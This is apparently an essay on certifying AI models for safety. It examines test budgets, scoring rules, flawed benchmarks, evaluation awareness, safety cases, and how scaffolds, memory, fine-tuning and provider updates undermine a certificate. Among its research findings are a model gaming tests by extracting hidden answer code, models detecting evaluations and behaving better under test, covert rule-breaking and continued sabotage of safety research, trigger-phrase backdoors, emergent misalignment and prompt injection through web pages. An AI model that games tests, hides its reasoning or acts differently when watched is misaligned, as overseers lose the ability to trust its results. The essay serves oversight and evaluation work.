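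Recent research has focused on the token budget because testers can raise it without special skill. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. The effect was larger on cyber tasks, where AISI measured the "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a set success rate (here 80 per cent). For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

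A low token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and would use billions on one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens and passed any model that didn't finish would have passed all of them.

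An attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. In related work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. M's model averaged 9 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and the certificate's limit is 12 steps. If each doubling added one step, the model would reach the limit at 800 million tokens.

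Extra computing doesn't always improve performance, and it gets expensive. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns, with performance levelling off at some computing budget in every release period studied. In AISI's study, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is therefore much better evidence of a limit than a single low score.

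A score that has levelled off can still mislead. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind AISI's budget comparisons, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that an apparent limit may come from a cap on turns or a timeout. They also let models submit up to 999 answers per task, and repeated submission improved results on every benchmark where they tried it. This matters for a certificate because a real attacker can usually try again too.

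Sometimes a model gets stuck before it reaches the part of the test that matters. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the office network, so the result didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version later finished the range.

Testers can't try everything, so they need a standard for when to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether they give reasons to believe that testers will try as hard as likely attackers to draw out a model's capabilities. An authority could adopt the same standard and name the assumed attacker on the certificate, for example a criminal group with €50,000 to spend. That certificate would be weak evidence that the model is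 safe against a hostile state.

### How scoring rules change a result

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, at a success rate of 50 per cent. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

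| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models. If a law refused certificates to models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule but fail under either of the others.

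None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as success exaggerates how well the model does the work it was given. But in a test of dangerous abilities, counting it as failure could hide one of those abilities, because breaking into the testing software is a skill an attacker would value. The authority should choose a rule before the test and publish the results under all three.

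The tasks themselves may be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop using a popular set of programming tasks, partly because of contamination, meaning that the tasks had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation.

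OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgements, found 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249. Some tasks reject correct programs because they demand details that the instructions never mentioned, which makes models look worse than they are. Others make models look better than they are by accepting incomplete programs, because their checks cover too little. Adding a fixed percentage to a score therefore cannot correct it.

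The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. A certificate with a pass mark of 80 per cent would partly reward models for satisfying faulty checks. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but an authority would find it harder to notice a faulty question about, say, biology that only a few experts can answer.

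### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models not to break rules secretly and tested them in 26 settings (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

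But both models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested itself reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Training without a safety aim also made such mentions more common. In an experimental run that aimed only to improve a model's abilities, Apollo Research and OpenAI saw the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rise from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

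In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that newer training runs had also increased models' reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor them. But in one test that gives a model a motive to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in the experimental run to 2.7 per cent in the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

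In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked to. They asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The scores don't measure how often models notice tests without being prompted, and they are reliable only if the models answered honestly.

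Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes larger effects. The firm Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60 per cent of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17 per cent. Such scenarios are probably easier to recognise than an ordinary refund claim. Li and colleagues add that a model may also behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

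Running more trials doesn't solve this problem. Suppose M's model passes 1,000 tasks but recognises 800 of them as tests and is careful in those. Only the other 200 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound on its failure rate is 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If it recognises every task, even three million clean trials put no bound on its failure rate in use.

A model might also have learned to please graders in general. OpenAI has studied this by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain feature in answers and another authority preferred the opposite, while the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far each copy followed its grader. Copies of versions from later in a training run sided with the grader more often. If M's model did the same, its test results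 would partly measure how well it guesses what the certifying authority wants.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being in an evaluation so often that the results would have been unreliable. An authority should also be able to decline to assess a model. If it can only pass or fail a model, it will be under pressure to issue a certificate based on evidence that its own testers don't trust.

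### Combining tests and examining the model's internals

One response is to use several tests with different weaknesses. AISI looked for models that would sabotage AI safety research and found none that did so unprompted. It then tested whether they would continue sabotage that had already begun. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. All four models would have received the same result if certification had relied only on the first test.

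If two tests each miss a fault one time in five, for unrelated reasons, both miss it one time in 25. But a model that recognises both as tests may pass both for that reason, and the second result then adds almost no evidence. Combining tests helps more with flaws specific to one test, such as a badly designed scenario, than with a weakness they share.

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in the numbers a model computes as it runs. Heidari and colleagues built simple detectors for six models with published weights. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, each detector scored above 0.7 at telling tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and on individual prompts the detectors' results barely matched what the models wrote. A tester who reads only a model's output could therefore miss most of its awareness. *Towards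 Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such checks a lower bound for another reason, that developers often show outsiders only part of a model's reasoning.

Anthropic has looked for internal evidence that its models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that in about 29 per cent of the records from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In an earlier experiment, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful requests when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness.

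Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or its suspicion of a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real criminals. The experiment doesn't settle which is right. This matters a great deal for a certificate, because if the first explanation is right, a passed test overstates how well the model behaves in real use.

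It is also hard to know when a detector is right. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that no earlier method could both label the individual cases in which a model recognised a test and keep the model from regularly mentioning it. Researchers therefore train models in which they know whether the model has recognised a test, but a detector that works on those may not work on M's model. Outside testers can't examine a closed model's internals unless its developer lets them. OpenAI warns that training a model until the detector finds nothing may only teach the model to avoid detection.

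Finding very few faults in testing might be a reason for concern. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to evade detection. METR says that traditional testing before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An authority certifying such a model would have to examine how the developer trains and monitors it, as well as the finished product.

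### Safety cases and bounded claims

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claims depend on tests. For example, M might claim that its shopping agent can't spend more than €50 of its owner's money without her approval. M could cite a test in which the model obeyed only 4 of 500 planted texts, but the true rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent, or higher if the model recognised the tests. M would have a stronger argument if it cited its payment system, which blocks anything above €50 in total, because if that system works, the claim is true however badly the model behaves.

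The authority would then have to test the payment system, which is ordinary software and much easier to check than a model. But the argument covers only the owner's money, not the risk that the agent reveals her address to a thief, and a reviewer who didn't think of that risk might approve the case. Where a claim does depend on the model's behaviour, the safety case is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, along with the results, how easily models recognise each test, so that reviewers can give less weight to tests that are easily recognised.

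Some safety arguments work by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This avoids repeating the whole assessment for every model. But if Anthropic had overlooked something in Fable 5, the mistake would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

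A certificate can also be limited to specific risks. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded only that it was a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves without permission. METR estimated a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, and noted that the model's architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways critical to those risks. Someone worried about fraud or discrimination could see that the conclusion didn't cover those risks.

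M's certificate could similarly replace "Pass" with a bound. Under "Keeping to instructions", it might state that version 4.2 exceeds its instructions in at most 0.63 per cent of tasks like those attached, with 95 per cent confidence, provided it didn't recognise them as tests. The software firm could use that figure, unlike "Pass", to estimate the refund agent's losses and decide how much insurance to buy.

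A bound of 0.63 per cent may be low enough when each failure costs the shop at most €100, but not when a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon. For harms that serious, testers can't run enough trials to get the bound low enough. The certificate would have to rest on evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability even when testers try hard to elicit it, or on safeguards that work however the model behaves.

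## When a model's certificate stops applying

The specimen certificate for version 4.2 of Company M's model is valid for twelve months, or until M changes the weights. Within a week, the software firm behind the refund agent could change almost everything else. It might rewrite the agent's instructions, let it browse the web, raise its refund ceiling or give it a memory. The certificate would still be accurate, because it only describes how certain weights performed in certain tests. But the agent could end up so different from what the testers examined that a shop could learn little about it from their results.

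### New instructions

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a scaffold gives the model before every task. Suppose the firm replaces "follow the shop's refund policy" with "settle every complaint in one message". M's model exceeded its instructions in only 2 of the certificate's 1,000 tasks, but the testers wrote those instructions. An agent with the firm's new prompt may depart from the refund policy more often.

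Firms edit prompts constantly, so a certificate that lapsed with each edit would be useless. The software firm could instead rerun the instruction test with its own prompt. At ten cents per simulated claim, 1,000 claims would cost €100.

EU law already has a test for changes to high-risk AI systems. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change creates a "new" system in law, which needs a new assessment. Under a similar test in the EU's machinery rules, an unplanned change counts if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

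The definition doesn't depend on how a firm makes the change. Adding one sentence to a prompt could be a substantial modification, for example if the employer told its screening agent to favour applicants without career breaks. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some deployers will still change a system's behaviour through prompts instead of training, so they can argue that the modification isn't substantial. A prompt can also change what an agent is used for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system built for an ordinary use becomes high-risk when someone repurposes it for a sensitive one.

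### Web access and payments

Next, the firm lets the refund agent open couriers' tracking pages. The certificate's test results still apply, because the testers planted instructions in web pages as well as emails. The model obeyed 4 of 500. But the agent will now encounter more planted instructions. If it opens one page for each of its 18,000 daily claims, and one page in 1,000 contains planted instructions, it will read 18 of them a day. At the rate observed in the test, it would obey about one a week. At 1.8 per cent, the highest rate consistent with the test, it would obey one every three days.

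The shop then raises the refund ceiling from €100 to €10,000. The payment system still enforces a limit that the model can't change, as the certificate requires, so the agent meets the condition even though the possible losses are larger.

Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb used by Spain's data protection authority. An agent shouldn't read untrusted text, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people if it does all three without human oversight. The refund agent does, so it would have broken this rule from the start. The shop would have to remove one of the three or have staff oversee the agent's work. Staff oversight is reasonable for a €10,000 refund but expensive for a €20 one.

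### The same model in another scaffold

A better scaffold can also raise a model's abilities, sometimes greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model, depending on the scaffold.

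The scores came from two harnesses, the software connecting the model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
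|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Different effort settings explain little of the gap between the two best scores. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is still 36 percentage points. At that setting, the higher-scoring run also cost less, at $17,332 in the Provider Adapter compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

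In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in set-ups that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize published Astra's results under both set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with 62.7 per cent.

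ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its own provider's tools. An authority testing for dangerous abilities should care more about the second, because a criminal will use whatever works. Let S(θ, Σ) be the score of a model with weights θ in a scaffold Σ. Testers who use their own scaffold Σ₀ and find a score below the limit L have shown that

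S(θ, Σ₀) < L.

The authority would like to know that

max S(θ, Σ) < L,

where the maximum covers every scaffold an attacker could build. No test can establish this, because attackers may build better scaffolds later. The certificate can therefore become outdated even if nobody touches the model. M's model averaged 9 of 32 steps in its simulated network attack, against a limit of 12, so a scaffold that helped it by a third would bring it to the limit. The authority should retest the model when much better scaffolds become available, even if the twelve months aren't over.

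### Memory and drift

Suppose the firm now lets the refund agent keep notes from one customer to the next. After a few weeks, it has noted that claims about a certain courier are usually genuine, and it starts paying them without checking. Its weights, prompt and tools have not changed, but the testers examined the model without these notes.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release. According to Nannini and colleagues, choosing among documented tools or using information from the current conversation isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. If an agent retrains its own weights on data from use, that may well be a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is gradual drift, such as when an agent's memory slowly changes how it works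 or when it combines tools in new ways that nobody planned.

The EU's general guide to product rules doesn't settle when an agent that changes gradually becomes a new product. It treats a software update as creating a new product if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the firm then supplies the modified product. Nannini and colleagues object that this test suits separate updates but not an agent with a memory, which changes a little with every customer and may never be supplied again.

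Drift can also be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the refund agent normally approves 60 per cent of claims, and the firm tests it each week on a new random sample of 500 claims. The approval rate would usually vary by chance between 56 and 64 per cent, so a rise to 70 per cent would stand out. With only 50 claims, the usual range would be 46 to 74 per cent, and the firm could easily miss the same rise.

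Once the firm notices a change, it still has to find the cause. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules. The firm could then run the same claims with last month's memory. If the approval rate returned to 60 per cent, the notes added since then would be the likely cause, and the firm could delete them.

Without such records, they argue, a high-risk agent can't comply with the Act. Its provider must show that the agent remains accurate, robust and open to human oversight, so it must know when the agent's behaviour leaves the range it assessed. A provider that can't tell real drift from ordinary variation can't show this. The argument is persuasive where the provider can't detect drift at all. It is less certain where the provider notices changes but can't explain every one, since the Act requires human oversight only as far as is appropriate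 and proportionate. The paper, from April 2026, also treats these duties as already binding, but they now start in December 2027 for agents such as the employer's.

The Act lets providers plan for some learning. Changes that they describe in advance and include in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) uses this rule in a design for agents that assess credit. The agent can improve its scaffold only by making edits from a fixed range, and it can't change the model, so an examiner can inspect the possible edits beforehand. However, the design has no way to monitor bias, which would be a serious gap in an agent that screens CVs.

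### Further training

The software firm might also fine-tune M's model on past conversations between staff and customers. This creates new weights, so the certificate no longer applies, even if the training is useful.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The insecure-code experiment that Hadfield cites comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a user's request for code with code containing undisclosed security flaws. They asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

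Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user in the examples had requested it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant harming its users without telling them.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Those models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed them.

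Later studies found the same pattern with other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and up to 40 per cent of answers were harmful. OpenAI also found it after reinforcement learning, and largely reversed it with a few hundred good examples. The highest rate had risen to about 50 per cent by the time *Nature* published the original team's work in January 2026.

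These researchers deliberately chose bad training data, so the effect of training on ordinary bad customer service is less clear. Still, if the shop's staff often invented excuses to avoid paying refunds, the firm should check whether its new model has become less honest about other things.

European law has a much looser test for further training. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

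M used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for its model is 1.2 × 10^25. Suppose the software firm trains on 6,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is less than a millionth of the threshold. The insecure-code experiment used the same number of examples. A firm could therefore make a model much less safe without coming anywhere near the Commission's figure.

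If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation M used, the threshold is a third of the Act's general one, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A firm that crossed it would have to document its own changes and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't settle whether several smaller modifications count together.

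The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the one-third criterion, and says it may change its approach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives the figure of one third. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the criterion for missing changes that alter behaviour without much computation. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, which may be a mistake for 18 July 2025, when the Commission published the guidelines described here.

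The criterion serves mainly to spare small firms a large provider's paperwork, and it does this well, but it shouldn't determine whether a safety certificate still applies. A certificate should stop applying after any change to the model's weights, though a firm that fine-tunes a certified model could repeat the cheaper tests first and run the network attack test only if the results gave cause for concern.

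### Updates by the provider

M might retrain version 4.2 itself and go on selling it under the same name. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything M does to its model after the main pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the law would treat the result as the same model even if M used far more than a third of the original computation. But M must keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks continuously.

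Unlike continuous duties, a certificate requires someone to decide when one model ends and another begins, because its results come from particular weights. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The update had looked good in OpenAI's own tests, but the company began withdrawing it within days. A refund agent built on such a model might have become much easier to talk into paying, even though the agent's provider had changed nothing.

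M should therefore give each set of weights its own version number and let customers stay on a version until they have tested the next. But strict rules can discourage repairs. If M retrained the model to fix a dangerous weakness, customers would have to choose between the certified original, which still has the weakness, and the repaired model, which is uncertified.

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a device's maker can submit a plan stating which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. M could agree a similar plan for small safety repairs, with a fixed set of tests before each release.

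### A second model

To save money, the software firm adds another company's model to summarize each customer's message. M's model then decides on the refund from the summary. M's certificate still accurately describes M's model. But if a customer tricks the summarizing model into writing "staff have approved this claim", M's model may pay the refund without ever receiving the suspicious text.

Certifying two models separately wouldn't rule out harm from using them together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied how people could divide a harmful job between a capable model that refuses such requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model only has to help with steps that look harmless. One such pair produced code with security flaws in 43 per cent of attempts, while neither model alone did so in more than 3 per cent.

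The Commission's draft guidelines would at least assess linked agents together, as with the divided CV-screening agent. The technical standards are further behind. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standards don't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up over many sessions, or agents that connect to tools outside their original list.

### Weights that anyone can download

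If M published its model's weights, the certificate would cover only the file M released, not copies that others had altered to remove the refusals. The authority could still withdraw the certificate, but the copies would continue to work, and firms would learn only that they could no longer rely on the tests.

That warning might still be useful to honest firms. If each agent's register entry names its model, the authority can write to every registrant whose agent uses the withdrawn version. The authority can't reach people who never registered, who are the most likely to want a model without refusals.

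### Checking which model is running

The software firm uses M's model over the internet, so it needs a way to tell whether its requests are really going to version 4.2. The simplest check is to compare the model's weights with the fingerprint recorded in the certificate. An inspector can do this with the file on M's computers, and someone who downloads published weights can do it with their own copy.

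The fingerprint doesn't show how much a model has changed. A compressed copy that behaves almost identically fails the check, just as a completely retrained model does. Providers often serve compressed copies to save money, so testers should examine the copy that customers will use.

A matching file also doesn't prove that M's servers are using it, or using it correctly. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had several faults in the systems that run Claude. One fault, in its worst hour, sent 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The faults were outside the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights wouldn't have revealed them.

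Attested hardware can show what a server has loaded. A special processor measures the software and weights at start-up and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer put in the chip. The software firm can compare the signed measurement with the certificate. The measurement can also cover the classifiers that M's certificate requires. If the same protected hardware signs every answer, M can't show the inspector one server and send customers to another.

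Attestation doesn't show whether the measured software works well, and it depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from modern server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which M has, so the authority would also have to inspect M's data centres.

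A checker can test M's service statistically without M's cooperation, by sending the same questions many times to the service and to a reference copy, then testing whether the answers differ by more than chance. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. They found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. With about ten answers per question, their method detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time.

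M's weights are secret, so the authority would have to record many of the model's answers when it certified the model and compare later answers with them. The comparison can detect a substitution or heavy compression, but it doesn't reveal the cause. It would probably miss a change that affects only rare requests, such as those containing the trigger phrase in the insecure-code experiment. If M diverted one request in 50 to a cheaper model, 98 per cent of the answers would still come from the certified model. M could also recognise the checker's questions and use version 4.2 only for those, so the checker should send its questions through ordinary customers' accounts.

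### Joining the certificate to the register

The refund agent's register entry could name version 4.2 and its certificate, and list the agent's tools, any memory and the system that enforces each limit. The certificate would list the conditions under which its results apply. The registrar's software could compare the entry with the certificate whenever either changed. A customer's agent would only need to see whether the certificate covers this use, so the refund ceiling could stay confidential.

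| Change to the refund agent | New information in its entry | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | None, unless the agent's purpose changes | Covered |
| Access to web pages | Web browser | Covered |
| Ceiling raised to €10,000 | New ceiling, enforced by the payment system | Covered |
| Memory across customers | Memory | Not covered until the firm tests the agent with it |
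| Fine-tuning by the firm | Fingerprint of the new weights | Not covered |
| M replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 | Reported by M for every agent on 4.2 | Not covered until the authority certifies 4.3 |
| Second model added | The second model and any certificate it has | Not covered until the firm tests the pair |

The result for the ceiling shows a flaw in the specimen certificate, which requires a spending limit but sets no maximum. Adding a condition that a person must approve any payment above €500 would fix this. Changes to the prompt are harder to deal with, because software can't easily judge whether new wording makes an agent reckless. The firm would have to rerun the instruction test and keep the result in case of a dispute.

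The link would also let one decision by M affect many agents at once. If 3,000 agents used version 4.2 and M replaced it overnight, none of them would still be covered by the certificate, and cautious shops and customers' agents might refuse to deal with them. For routine updates, M should have to keep the old version running for, say, 60 days. If the authority found a dangerous fault, it could suspend only the affected permission, as with a disputed registration.

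This relies on firms declaring their tools truthfully. M could check some of these declarations, because a scaffold normally sends the model a description of the available tools with each request. If the refund agent's entry listed three tools and its requests described five, M could ask the firm to correct the entry. But a firm could give a tool a misleading description, and if it ran the model from downloaded weights, its requests would never reach M.

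## Who would issue certificates, and who would check them

Someone has to test Company M's model, decide whether it passes and withdraw the certificate when it no longer applies. A public agency could do all of this, a government could license private bodies to do it, or developers could hire their own auditors.

| | Public agency | Licensed private bodies | Auditor hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
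| Who sets the standard | Lawmakers or the agency | Government sets outcomes; each body writes its own requirements | Often the developer, in its own safety policy |
| Who tests | The agency's staff | The body that the developer chooses | The auditor, or the developer while the auditor checks its records |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer | The developer |
| Who can withdraw approval | The agency | The body; government can also revoke the body's licence | The auditor can refuse to sign but usually can't stop sales |

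A public agency doesn't depend on M for its income, so it has less reason to be lenient. But it needs staff who can test advanced models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) said that no American agency was well placed to audit AI or had the resources for it. Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI, have since become some of the most capable testers, but neither issues certificates.

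Public agencies can also be secretive. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish it. A secret review may be useful to the government, but M's customers couldn't treat it as a certificate because they wouldn't know what M had passed.

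### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed the second arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield still recommends it as a way to attract private investment and new ideas to AI regulation.

The government starts by setting an outcome, preferably one it can measure. For example, it might require that fewer than one in 100,000 purchases made by agents go wrong because of hidden text on web pages. It doesn't specify how developers should achieve this.

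Private bodies then apply for licences to regulate developers. One might plan to test every model on thousands of web pages with planted instructions, while another might make developers screen each page before the model reads it. The government licenses each body that can show its requirements are likely to achieve the outcome.

The law requires M to sign up with one of the licensed bodies, but M can choose which. M pays the body's fees and follows its requirements, and the body can penalise M or withdraw M's certificate. The government monitors the results for each body's clients. If too many purchases go wrong among one body's clients, the government can fine the body, attach conditions to its licence or revoke it.

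Unlike an ordinary auditor, the private body writes the detailed rules as well as checking compliance with them. It can therefore replace an outdated test without waiting for new legislation. That would be useful in cybersecurity, where a hard test can become too easy within months. A body could also hold licences in several countries, so that M would have to satisfy only one set of requirements.

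This works best for harms that happen often enough to count. If no one uses AI to make a biological weapon for ten years, the government can't tell whether the strict bodies prevented an attack or nobody tried. It would have to judge each body by its methods, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

The government also has to decide between outcomes that conflict. Guha and colleagues point out that stronger privacy can make discrimination harder to reduce. For example, a tester checking whether the employer's CV-screening agent treats men and women equally may need information about applicants that privacy rules discourage employers from collecting. If the government left such trade-offs to private bodies, they might choose whatever was cheapest for their clients.

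### Whether developers would choose the most lenient body

One objection is that M will choose whichever body is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. The pressure to please clients could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few of them. If four bodies shared eight developers equally, a body that lost one client would lose half its business. Senator Warner's draft bill would forbid a certifying body from earning most of its revenue from one provider, but a body with two frontier clients could easily break that rule.

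Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government can revoke a lenient body's licence. Whether this deters leniency depends on how likely the government is to notice it. Suppose that being lenient brings a body an extra €2 million a year, and that its licence is worth €20 million in future profits. If q is the yearly chance of losing the licence, leniency doesn't pay when

q × €20 million > €2 million,

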